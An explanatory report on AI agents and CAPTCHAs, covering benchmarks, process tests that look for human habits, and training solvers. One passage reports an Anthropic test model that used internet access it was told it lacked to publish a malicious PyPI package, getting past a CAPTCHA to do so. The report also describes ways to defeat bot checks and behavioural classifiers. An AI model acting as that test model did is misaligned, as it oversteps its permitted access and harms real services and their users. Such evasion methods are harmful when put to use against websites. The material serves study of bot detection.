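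Later that year, the bot-detection company Roundtable tested three agents on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. Roundtable sells an alternative to puzzles, so it benefits if puzzles look weak, but these results don't make reCAPTCHA v2 look especially weak. The two free image models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran on a laptop passed 92.6% of their sessions. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is loose, but in 2025 a small program written for the grid was probably still better at solving it than a leading general model.

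### HLL's ten families of puzzle

Song and colleagues published HLL in June 2026. Its name stands for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". They tested eight models on ten families of puzzle that resemble CAPTCHAs already in use, unlike Next-Gen CAPTCHAs and TuringSpace, whose designers set out to stop agents. Four of the families mainly require recognition or reasoning:

- typing distorted text
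- selecting all the pictures in a category
- solving arithmetic and logic problems
- choosing the patch that completes a picture.

The other six depend more on a precise movement or a correct sequence of moves:

- dragging a slider
- dragging a jigsaw piece into place
- clicking objects in a photograph in a given order
- clicking icons in a given order
- swapping misplaced tiles to restore a picture
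- moving pieces on a small board to make five in a row.

Each agent worked in a simulated browser. It saw the page, chose an action and saw the result, and repeated this until it submitted an answer or ran out of moves or time. The basic test used a page with only the puzzle on it. A second version surrounded the puzzle with ordinary web page content, sometimes including decoy buttons. Five puzzle families also had a harder version, with tighter limits, more choices or more tiles to put back. For eight families, the simulator also checked whether the agent's actions supported its answer.

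The table shows the average percentage of puzzles each model solved. The harder version and the action checks cover only some families, so each of those scores stands next to the model's score for the same families on clean pages. (The clean scores for the five families are calculated from the results for each family.)

| Model | Ten families: clean | Ten families: cluttered | Five families: clean | Five families: harder | Eight families: clean | Eight families: actions checked |
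|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 97.8 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.7 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 32.6 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
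| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.0% on clean pages in HLL, while o3 scored 40.0% on *Open CaptchaWorld* a year earlier. The two benchmarks share no puzzles, so the difference is not an exact measure of progress. However, no model in *Open CaptchaWorld* could solve sliding puzzles, while the best model in HLL solved them almost every time.

Success rates varied widely between puzzle families. Clicking icons in order was the hardest. The eight models averaged 21% on it, and even Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 55.5%. Opus also solved only 63% of the board puzzles, while Gemini solved 88%. GPT-5.4 solved over 96% of the jigsaws but fewer than 37% of the tile puzzles. A website operator who knew which model was being used could choose a puzzle that model solves poorly, but operators normally don't know, and an attacker can try several models.

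Clutter on the page affected some agents much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 11 points, while GPT-5.4 lost nothing on average. Some agents clicked on other parts of the page or spent many moves rereading it without starting the puzzle. Others seemed to click where the target would have been on the clean page. Real CAPTCHAs nearly always appear alongside other content, so the cluttered scores are probably more realistic.

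Making the puzzles harder cut Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by about 36 points, from 97.8% on the ordinary puzzles in those five families to 62.0%. The difference between the headline averages, 90.0% and 62.0%, is only 28 points. This doesn't make harder puzzles a good defence, because Song and colleagues tested no people, and smaller handles and tighter limits may hinder people more than programs, as extra distortion did with text.

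Small differences between the scores mean little. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5% of the sliding puzzles on clean pages and 100% on cluttered ones, which is hard to explain except by the particular puzzles it was given. Qwen-Max's average rose from 0.7% to 2.5% when the simulator also checked its actions, even though an extra check cannot raise the score on the same puzzles.

### Right answers with the wrong movements

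The action checks produced the largest drops. The simulator recorded the agent's actions and checked them against rules that varied by puzzle. A drag had to include a press, a movement and a release, cover enough distance and make no sudden jumps. When an agent clicked several targets in order, its clicks could not all land at nearly the same distance and direction from each target's centre, because people's clicks vary more. In the selection puzzles, an agent failed if it kept repeating a wrong choice. In the tile and board puzzles, every move had to follow the rules.

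With these checks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been behind it, came first with 45.0%. The largest drop was on the tile puzzles, where Claude Opus 4.6 went from 96.5% to zero. GPT-5.4 went from 68.5% to zero on the sliders.

A fall to zero suggests that a rule rejected something the agent did every time, such as the way it made each move. If so, a fairly small change might fix it without changing how the model understands the puzzle. For example, software told to drag from one point to another could move the pointer through the points in between instead of making a single jump. Attackers have already trained programs to move the pointer naturally enough to earn good scores from reCAPTCHA v3.

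The results show that the right answer and a plausible way of reaching it are separate, and that the agents of early 2026 often produced one without the other. They do not measure how often agents would pass on real websites. Song and colleagues say that HLL does not reproduce the full bot detection of a working service. Real services also check the browser, the network and the account history, which could make them stricter than HLL, or more lenient towards an agent working in its owner's signed-in browser. Nobody tested the checks on people, so the false rejection rate is unknown, and a careful person who clicks the exact centre of every icon might also fail.

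HLL allowed up to 20 minutes for each puzzle, but real CAPTCHAs expire much sooner. The shorter limit caused trouble for an Anthropic model that encountered a CAPTCHA on a live website in April 2026.

### Two reports from September 2026

In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) compares two reports that appeared within days of each other. In one, an Anthropic model struggled at length with ordinary CAPTCHAs, while in the other, an OpenAI model finished a game made of absurdly difficult ones. Schneier found it hard to know what to believe.

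The first comes from a security test of Claude Mythos 5 in April. Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. It had also told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, which required an account. Anthropic later published a transcript of more than a thousand pages.

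PyPI's registration form had a CAPTCHA. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* describes the model failing to type five letters, then failing a puzzle with pictures of crocodiles, then getting one with frogs. In another puzzle, it had to pick the shape that did not match the others, and it went over the same images repeatedly. At one point it did not realise that a CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) reports that the model also failed a slider CAPTCHA while trying to get a phone number.

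Estimates of how much of the transcript these attempts fill vary widely. Inc. Russia puts it at about 150 of the 1,022 pages, Infobae at hundreds of pages, and Colin Fraser, the data scientist who drew attention to the struggle, at something like 95%. Fraser's figure looks too high, because the model published its package about three-quarters of the way through its 1,881 actions, and before that it had spent a long time looking for an email provider and a phone number.

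Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that the test had stumped the model, but the model eventually passed, registered an account and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. Besides having to recognise the pictures, the model had to submit the form before the token for the solved CAPTCHA expired, which happens after a short time. It took too long over the remaining steps at first, and succeeded once it worked faster.

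On 7 September, Sharif Shameem of OpenAI posted a video of GPT-6 Astra completing all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that makes fun of CAPTCHAs. The tasks include finding symbols in the dark, parking a self-driving car, playing chess against Deep Blue and getting through a dancing game. According to unwire.hk's *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試* (2026), Astra used the game's normal controls. An earlier agent had reached the end of the game in March, but by reading and changing the web page's code.

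Both reports can be true because the models faced different tasks under different conditions. Agarwal's game tests whether a player can see, plan and control a pointer across many unfamiliar puzzles, and Astra is very good at that. But the game has no account to protect, so it doesn't need to check for a suspicious browser or network. Most people also wouldn't pass the game, though they should be able to pass a CAPTCHA. One reader of Schneier's post was stuck on the fourth level, which asks for vegetables, and another found the answer by trial and error.

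Mythos 5 had easier puzzles but a harder surrounding task, because it also had to handle a registration form, an email address and a deadline during a run of many hours. It seems to have done some of this by writing code that sent answers to the server, which meant dealing with details that a person using a browser doesn't have to consider. At one point it checked the answer's format and the cookies but still could not work out why the server had rejected the answer.

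The software around a model can also greatly affect its results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles, whose rules the player has to discover, when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% on the same puzzles when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. If memory alone can matter that much, one model's trouble over hundreds of actions is weak evidence of what another model can do in a different set-up. Neither report gives a pass rate, since each describes a single run.

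The Mythos 5 run is the more informative of the two for websites because it took place on a live service. The model needed a lot of time and computing to get past the CAPTCHA. That would matter to an attacker who wanted 100,000 accounts, but it did not protect PyPI from an attacker who needed only one account. Astra's performance suggests that newer models will spend less time on the puzzles themselves.

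### Refusing is different from failing

An agent may also stop at a CAPTCHA because its developer has told it to. When OpenAI introduced Operator, an early browser agent, in January 2025, it said the agent would ask the user to take over when a CAPTCHA appeared. Developers have barred most publicly available chat agents from solving CAPTCHAs, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT solves CAPTCHAs if you tell it they're fake* (2025), though as the title suggests, the restriction does not always hold. It is also unclear whether the restriction covers checks without a puzzle, such as the Cloudflare box that the ChatGPT agent clicked.

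An agent that hands the puzzle to its user complies with the website's test in a narrow sense, because a person does solve it. But as with hired solvers, a solved puzzle doesn't show who carries out the rest of the task.

Researchers testing agents have to separate refusals from failures, because counting refusals as failures makes a CAPTCHA look stronger than it is. Suppose an agent can solve 90% of the puzzles it attempts but declines four out of five. Its reported pass rate would be 18%, but an attacker with an equally capable model that never declines would pass 90% of the time. Roundtable's comparison of detectors had this problem with hCaptcha. Luo and colleagues partly avoided it by telling their agents that they were CAPTCHA solvers.

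Mythos 5 kept trying, so its difficulties were not a refusal. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model had its usual safety training but ran without the extra filters and monitoring used in the released versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the model did.

An agent's refusal to solve a CAPTCHA can therefore protect a website even when the agent is able to solve it. Early on, the model reasoned that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet" and that attacking the real PyPI would not be acceptable, but it later concluded that everything was a simulation. An agent that treated the CAPTCHA as a sign to stop would have ended the attack there. But the website can't control whether an agent refuses. That depends on the developer's rules and whether the agent follows them,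 and an attacker can look for a model that has no such rules.

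## Puzzles designed to stop AI agents

AI agents can now solve most of the puzzles that websites use, so several research groups have looked for new ones that are easy for people but hard for models. They have found some, but it is less clear how long these puzzles will stay hard for models, partly because a program that generates puzzles can also help train a model to solve them.

### Hidden pictures and folded cubes

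*IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt, used optical illusions. An image generator hides one picture in another, so that a person might see the Eiffel Tower in the shapes of a forest. The user chooses among four descriptions. One names the hidden object, and the other three describe only the forest, some at length as bait for models, which tend to prefer long descriptions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of 2024, missed the hidden object in all 30 pictures and chose the bait every time. Of 23 people, 20 passed on the first attempt. Most failures came from people who recognised a television character but did not know its name.

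An attacker who knows how the test works, as the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA assumes, could exploit the bait. Three of the four descriptions are about the same forest, so a program could pick the odd one out without looking at the picture.

*Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) targets a more general weakness, models' poor grasp of three-dimensional space. Its program builds a scene, computes the answer from the geometry and then draws the picture, so it can keep generating new questions. One type of question asks which cube a flat pattern folds into, and another asks what a person in the scene can see. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 31.0% correctly, while random guessing would get 21.4%.

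How well people did is harder to tell because the paper gives 89.5% in one table and 99.8% in another. It also counts a question as passed if at least two people got it right, so its pass rate is not the chance that any one person passes. The multiple-choice format is also a problem for websites, since a program guessing at random gets in about one time in five. Kharlamova and colleagues suggested that future puzzles have users move objects instead of choosing an answer.

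### Next-Gen CAPTCHAs and five weaknesses

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) introduced 27 new families of puzzle. Several of the researchers had worked on *Open CaptchaWorld*, where the best agent in May 2025 solved 40% of the puzzles. Less than a year later, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle in one of the older families, which asks the user to select an animal. Models also solved 80% to 90% of the puzzles in another family, Bingo, in which the player swaps two tiles to complete a line. An agent can break Bingo into small steps, checking each one as it reads the grid, works through the possible swaps and clicks two squares.

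The new families target five things that agents did badly:

| Weakness | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how a scene is arranged | Mirror | Select the reflections that do not match an object |
| Combining evidence over time | Structure From Motion | Select the clips in which moving dots trace the same solid shape |
| Counting exactly | Hole Counting | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
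| Remembering intermediate results | Box Folding | Choose the cube that a flat pattern folds into |
| Turning a decision into the right movement | Static Jigsaw | Drag the pieces into place |

For 25 of the 27 families, a script chooses the objects, layout and rules at random and records the solution as it draws the puzzle, so a server can make a new puzzle for every visitor without anyone labeling it. The other two, Mirror and a puzzle about shadows, use examples made by hand.

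The researchers tested six models on up to 519 puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved the most, at 5.9%, and the others solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. People solved 98.8%, taking 31 seconds on average. More reasoning hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest. In one failed jigsaw attempt, the agent clicked "Submit" without dragging any pieces.

### What the single-digit scores measure

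The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a family of puzzles only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90% of a sample from it. This is a sensible way to design a CAPTCHA, but it means the scores do not measure how well models handle new visual puzzles in general.

The 98.8% human success rate comes from 268 attempts by participants with a computer science background. Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without that background. Each tried one puzzle from each of the 27 families, and together they solved 85.2%. The lowest scorer, who was in their eighties, solved 18 of 27. Eight people are too few for a precise figure, but a test that rejects one in seven attempts by ordinary users would be a poor choice for a public website.

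A separate criticism, made in *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), is that several of the puzzles depend on animation or timed clicks, which screenshots cannot convey. In the puzzles that Liu and colleagues call "spooky", for example, a shape is visible only because it moves differently from the noise around it. An agent that sees one still picture at a time may fail however capable its model is.

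Ten of the 27 families use animated pictures, and another, Red Dot, requires timed clicks on dots as they appear. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 55 puzzles it was given from these 11 families and 8 of the 80 from the other 16. Without the moving and timed puzzles, its score would have been 10% instead of 5.9%. The interface therefore explains some of the failures, but GPT-5.2 also did very badly on the still puzzles.

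A website benefits when an AI agent fails a puzzle, whatever the cause, but a failure caused by the agent's interface may be easy to fix. An attacker could write software that records several frames and compares them, without waiting for a better model. Designers still use motion. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) presents 600 puzzles whose targets can be told apart from a moving background only by their own motion. A matching set without the background lets researchers measure how much of the difficulty the background causes.

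An agent can also solve some puzzles once it is told how they work. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro read the code for each puzzle family and write one hint for solving it. With the hint, Gemini 3 Flash went from 15% to 100% on Red Dot, so the timing had not made that puzzle impossible for an agent. Its overall score rose only from 3.2% to 6.4%, and most families stayed near zero. The small overall gain is encouraging for the designers, though a written hint is a much weaker attack than training.

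### TuringSpace

Ding, Zhai and colleagues published TuringSpace on 20 November 2026. It has 125 spatial puzzles that the player solves by clicking and dragging. In one, the player has to get a sofa around a corner in a corridor, moving it back and turning it if it sticks. The puzzles have no time limit. If a puzzle involves movement, the player steps through the frames one at a time, so the screenshots contain all the information needed to solve it.

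Each puzzle is a program that can generate new versions of itself. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the programs, and the researchers checked that random clicking almost never passed and that people could solve the puzzles easily. They then tested each model on three versions of every puzzle:

| | Puzzles solved | Solved in all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
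| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | 7.2% |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. People took 33 seconds per puzzle on average.

The human testers were three of the paper's authors, who had not helped build or review the puzzles but were not typical web users. In the Next-Gen study, participants without a computer science background scored 13.6 points lower. A similar drop here would put ordinary people at about 80%.

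The models could also have scored higher with more reasoning effort, since most ran at a medium level. On one version of each puzzle, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.2% at its lowest effort level to 83.2% at its highest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 29.6% to 74.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score hardly changed.

Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of the three strongest models' 380 classified failures, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. One model tried to straighten a crooked photograph, judged it level and submitted it three degrees off. No failure came from clicking in the wrong place, although misplaced clicks and drags had been a common problem for the mid-ranked models in HLL a few months earlier. Designers can therefore no longer rely on misplaced clicks to stop the strongest agents.

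### Why endless puzzles are also endless training data

A CAPTCHA generator has to produce each puzzle together with its answer, and a puzzle with its answer is also a training example. For a puzzle that takes several moves, the process works like this:

1. The generator creates a puzzle and the sequence of moves that solves it.
2. Software carries out the moves in a browser and records what the screen shows before each one.
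3. The puzzle's own checker confirms that the result is correct.
4. A model trains on these records, learning to predict the next move from what is on the screen.

When Golle attacked Asirra, he had to label photographs by hand. Here the designer's software does that work.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues used 55,000 solutions generated this way to fine-tune (further train for a particular task) a small model with 9 billion parameters. Its success rate on TuringSpace rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

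The test puzzles had new layouts and objects but belonged to the same 125 types as the training puzzles, so the 33.1% does not measure skill at unfamiliar types. An attacker may not need that skill, because anyone can see which type of puzzle a website uses. The training did help with other tasks, raising the model's score on a set of conventional CAPTCHAs from 56.4% to 73.6% and improving its answers to questions about videos of real rooms.

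Training on simpler puzzles can produce a much stronger solver. In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 16,000 puzzles of eight types based on existing CAPTCHAs, such as adding up dice and sliding a piece into place. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on worked solutions, and it reached a success rate of 68.1%. A second stage of training, using reinforcement learning, raised this to 82.9%. In that stage, they also rewarded the model on the hardest types for marking the relevant parts of the picture before it answered. They could give this reward automatically because the puzzle generator had recorded where everything was.

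The model also solved 71 of 100 CAPTCHAs that Wang and colleagues had screenshotted from live websites, though this did not test it against checks on behaviour. When 50 volunteers tried to tell the generated puzzles from real ones, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. An attacker can therefore use a good imitation of a website's puzzle generator instead of the original.

Some of the improvement from training comes from learning to submit an answer, which has little to do with seeing or reasoning. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter model as the TuringSpace study and raised its success rate from 11.4% to 71.7% on 20 types of puzzle. Before training, the model submitted an answer only about a fifth of the time, and it solved almost none of the puzzles that required it to press a button at the end. This makes the gain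 less impressive as a scientific result, but a website would still face a program that passes most of the time.

### How long a new puzzle lasts

Liu and colleagues' answer is to keep replacing the puzzles. Their scripts can generate more than the 519 in the test set, so a website could keep changing the ones it shows. But new puzzles from the same family stop only attackers who have memorised answers, not a model that has learned how to solve that family.

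New families of puzzles are a better defence. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) describes models trained on seven conventional types of CAPTCHA. Ding, Zhai and colleagues tested one of these models on TuringSpace, and it solved only 1.6% of the puzzles. Switching to a new family can therefore make a trained solver nearly useless until its owner retrains it. Designers can also produce new families faster now that AI models can write the programs.

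Attackers can use the same models to write imitation puzzles to train on, and the best general models may not need special training. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly three-quarters of TuringSpace without being fine-tuned on it. Models took some months to master some of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld*, but the strongest model was already nearly as good as people at TuringSpace when its puzzles were released.

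This suggests that each new set of puzzles stops agents for less time, but the evidence is not conclusive. Liu and colleagues discarded puzzle families that a model could solve, while TuringSpace did not. A designer who tested new families against GPT-6 Astra and kept only those it failed might get single-digit scores again. But such families must also be easy for people, whose abilities are not improving in the same way, so fewer tasks will meet both conditions as models improve.

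Renewing the puzzles also burdens users, who have to work out an unfamiliar task each time. The Next-Gen puzzles took people about three times as long as Google's picture puzzles took the students in California. One family of puzzles took two minutes on average, and another requires a download of more than 9 megabytes per puzzle.

Hired workers are still the cheapest way around a new puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 17 puzzles for $6.50, or 39 cents each, while GPT-5.2 used $3,122 of computing to solve eight, or about $390 each. Liu and colleagues argue from the GPT-5.2 result that the cost of running models would ruin an attacker. A worker who charges $1 per thousand for ten-second puzzles would, at the same hourly rate, charge about $3 per thousand for these puzzles, or a third of a cent each, and would need no retraining when the website changed them.

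### What a 74% pass rate means

The gap between 74% and 94% is narrow but useful to researchers, because it is large enough to measure reliably and the failures show what the model still misreads.

For a website, a 74% pass rate means that the barrier has failed, because a program needs fewer than 1.5 attempts per account on average. Liu and colleagues consider even 50% a "critical failure", because an attacker may need only one success.

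If each result is independent of the others, a website would have to require ten correct TuringSpace puzzles in a row to bring GPT-6 Astra's pass rate down to 5%. Ten puzzles would take a person about five and a half minutes, and only 54% of people would pass.

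## Tests of how a task is done

When a program can solve the same puzzles as a person, a website can still look at how it solved them. HLL's action checks did this by rejecting sudden pointer jumps and clicks that were too regular. A *process test* can go further and look for habits that psychologists have measured in people for decades.

In the Stroop task, for example, the word "BLUE" appears in green letters, and the user has to click the green button. People respond more slowly when the word and the colour conflict, because they read the word automatically. A program may get every answer right without slowing down. Roundtable's *Proof of Human* uses this task to explain the company's approach. It says that someone could easily write a bot that imitates the Stroop effect, but that imitating all of human psychology at once would probably be much harder.

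### Same score, different clicks

In May 2026, Roundtable's researchers published a study that tested this idea on CogCAPTCHA30, which consists of a picture-grid CAPTCHA and 29 tasks from cognitive psychology. Mayank Agrawal, Milena Rmus and Mathew Hardy summarise the study in Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*. All three have doctorates in cognitive science, but they also work at Roundtable, which gives them a commercial interest in the result.

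On the CAPTCHA, people scored about the same as agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (t(98) = −0.29, p = 0.77). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 77% of the time. With 100 sessions split evenly, the true gap could still be almost half a standard deviation, so the result does not prove that the two groups were equally good.

The way they clicked did differ significantly. The researchers measured how sequential the clicks were, how often they changed direction and how many extra squares the participant selected. The other tasks have their own measures, for example:

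| Task | What the participant does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Names the colour of a word | Slowing down after a mistake |
| Mental rotation | Judges whether two turned shapes match or are mirror images | How accuracy changes with the angle |
| Iowa gambling | Picks cards from four decks with different risks | Repeating a choice after a win, switching after a loss |
| Information sampling | Uncovers hidden numbers, then picks the row with the higher average | How many numbers the participant uncovers |

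A classifier using such measures separated people from agents with an AUC of 0.88, even when their scores matched. Given a random person and a random agent, the classifier rates the person as more human 88% of the time. Across the 30 tasks, how closely agents matched people's scores was unrelated to how closely they matched people's habits.

An AUC of 0.88 is strong evidence that people and agents differ, but a classifier at that level would not protect a website well. If its scores for people and for agents follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 5% of people will still admit about half the agents. Combining three of the tasks raised the AUC to 0.97 against four models, which on the same assumption would admit about 15% of agents. Against a wider set of models, the AUC for those three tasks was 0.89.

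Some of the difference between agents and people may also come from how the experiment was set up. In the information-sampling task, the researchers told people that uncovering each number cost points, but the published prompt for the agents does not include this. An agent may therefore uncover more numbers than a person because it was given different instructions. In several tasks, the agents also typed coordinates or choices, while people clicked on the screen.

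The software that operates the browser can also produce differences. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that agents stood out for their click timing and for pointers that jumped from place to place. It attributes these signs to how automation tools generate mouse events, so they might be as easy to fix as the pointer jumps that HLL rejected.

### Training a model to act like a person

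The Roundtable team then tried to defeat its own test, using an information sampling task, the Iowa gambling task and the Wisconsin card-sorting task, in which the player must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes. The standard models were easy to detect. Their behavior differed from people's by an average of 1.07 standard deviations for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. Qwen, a far smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, was closer to people at 0.86. Centaur was the closest, at 0.44. Other researchers had built it by training a 70-billion-parameter model on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments.

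The team trained Qwen models in two ways. The first method trained the model to predict each choice that people had made. The second also trained it to match people's average habits over a whole session. For instance, if people repeated a winning choice 60% of the time and the model did so 80% of the time, training would push the model towards 60%. The second method targeted ten measures and left out eight others from the same tasks.

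The table shows how often the classifier rated a session as at least 50% likely to be human:

| Model | Ten target measures | Eight other measures | Tasks outside its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, trained on choices | 27.5% | 13.0% | 20.5% |
| 1.5 billion, trained on habits | 74.0% | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| 7 billion, trained on choices | 52.5% | 48.0% | 26.0% |
| 7 billion, trained on habits | 68.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% |

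Without this training, the smaller model passed 6.8% of the time and the larger one 17.4%, on the ten target measures.

Roundtable concludes that the gap "fully returns" when a model faces a new task, and that the test is robust if the model has no information about how it will be evaluated. The table doesn't support either claim very well. The small model trained on habits still passed 31% of the time on tasks outside its training, which is enough for a program that can try repeatedly. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on choices passed 48% of the time on the eight other measures, although it had no information about what the classifier measured. Its training required only recordings of people doing the same tasks.

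It also needed few recordings. Each model learned from about half of the 97 human participants in this part of the study. An attacker could collect a similar number of recordings by paying 50 people to do a few short tasks.

### Whether the difference will last

The argument for a lasting difference is that people think under limits that language models don't share. Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, by the same three researchers, points out that people can hold only a few things in mind, often have to act quickly and learn from a tiny part of what they see. A language model can use its whole context at once and has learned from billions of texts. Developers also have little reason to reproduce human lapses, because they train models to be useful. On this view, better models may behave less like people, and the results for Claude and GPT-5 fit this prediction.

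Independent evidence also shows that completing a task is different from doing it as a person would. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested four models on ten psychology experiments in a web browser and looked for 39 patterns that people reliably show. For example, people judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting do better when more of the dots move together. The models did not finish many of the sessions, and in those they finished, they reproduced some patterns reliably and others not at all.

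Centaur, a model built to imitate people, predicts a person's next choice well when given that person's earlier choices. But an attacker's program has to produce a whole session by itself, so each slightly unusual choice affects the next. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on both prediction and generation in three tasks. It found that Centaur's predictions were accurate, but the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's.

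All this shows that today's models don't behave like people by default, but it is much weaker evidence about what they could do if trained to. Critics can point out that every recording of a person passing the test is also an example a program can learn from, as happened with distorted text. Fernandez and colleagues cite early evidence that agents can already reproduce the shape of human response times, a pattern that a process test might use.

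A program also doesn't have to think like a person to pass. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur does not explain how the mind produces the choices it predicts. That is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but it would not matter to an attacker, because a website can record only outputs, even if clicks, choices and times are more detailed outputs than the final answer.

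Roundtable's researchers suggest generating new tasks continually, so that attackers always have to catch up. The drop in pass rates on unfamiliar tasks suggests that this would help. But the website would first need to record enough people doing each new task to know what normal behaviour looks like, and an attacker could hire people to collect the same kind of data. Keeping the measures secret would also help, at least against models trained on specific habits, but the test would no longer be public in the sense of the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA.

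Psychology experiments also take time, and Roundtable accepts that websites can't put ordinary visitors through them. It proposes using the experiments to learn which typing patterns go with human behaviour, and then checking only the typing. This would be much more convenient, but the study's results for 30 laboratory tasks do not show how well it would work. The company called the question of how far a program could fake these patterns "ongoing". It mainly argues that faking them would cost an attacker more than other kinds of fraud.

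### People who do not behave like the average person

A process test needs a standard of normal human behaviour, and some people will fall outside it. The Roundtable team based its standard on a fairly small sample from a single pool of participants, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

Several of the tasks are awkward choices for this purpose because psychologists use them to find differences between people. The information-sampling task comes from research on current and former drug users, and researchers developed the Iowa gambling task to study patients with damage to the front of the brain. A person with such an injury might therefore play in an unusual way. A website that recorded the results could also learn something about a visitor's health. In the Stroop task, some colour-blind people can't reliably tell the colours apart.

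Assistive software can make a person's behaviour look automated even when their thinking is typical. Dictation software may enter a whole sentence at once, and a screen reader can activate a button without moving the pointer. Roundtable lists instantly pasted text and pointers that jump between points as signs of a bot. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), most agents used the keyboard more than the mouse, as do many people who cannot use a mouse. The exception was Skyvern, whose mix of the two looked human. A detector that treated heavy keyboard use as suspicious could therefore reject a disabled person and admit Skyvern.

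A designer could include disabled people in the human sample and accept a wider range of behaviour, but that would make the test easier for programs to pass. An alternative test would have the same drawback as audio CAPTCHAs, because programs could take it too.

### A test that only an agent should pass

Some website operators want to keep people out. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for example, a person could pose as an agent. Several open-source projects offer tests for such sites, in which a visitor might have to list prime numbers or write a text whose character codes add up to a given total. People can't do this quickly, but a ten-line script can, so a correct answer shows only that the visitor is using a program.

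*aCAPTCHA*, which researchers at Nankai University published in March 2026, is meant to exclude both people and simple scripts. It has three rounds:

1. The server sends a dense technical report, averaging about 510 words, and a question with a short answer, such as the name of an enzyme. The clues are in different paragraphs, and the report includes a preliminary conclusion that turns out to be wrong.
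2. A second report refers to the first only indirectly, with phrases like "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". The visitor has to remember the first round to answer.
3. A third report depends on both earlier rounds.

The visitor has 15 seconds for each round and must send each answer to the right web address. One wrong or late answer ends the session. Reading 510 words in 15 seconds means reading about 2,000 words a minute, while people typically read about 240. A simple script is fast enough but can't understand the report.

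The researchers ran the test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 20 sessions. Its median time was 7.1 seconds per round. In 18 sessions (90%) it stayed within the limit in every round it reached, but some sessions ended with wrong answers. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the researchers recorded only 47, so at least seven sessions must have ended before the third round. The pass rate was therefore at most 13 of 20, or 65%.

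No people took the test. The researchers estimated from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds per round:

> 682 tokens ÷ 5 per second + 0.35 seconds to decide + 10 tokens ÷ 0.9 per second ≈ 148 seconds.

A token is about three-quarters of a word. The 148-second figure assumes that the person reads everything and types an answer of the maximum length. Someone who skimmed for the answer could be faster, but few people are likely to manage three such rounds in 15 seconds each without help.

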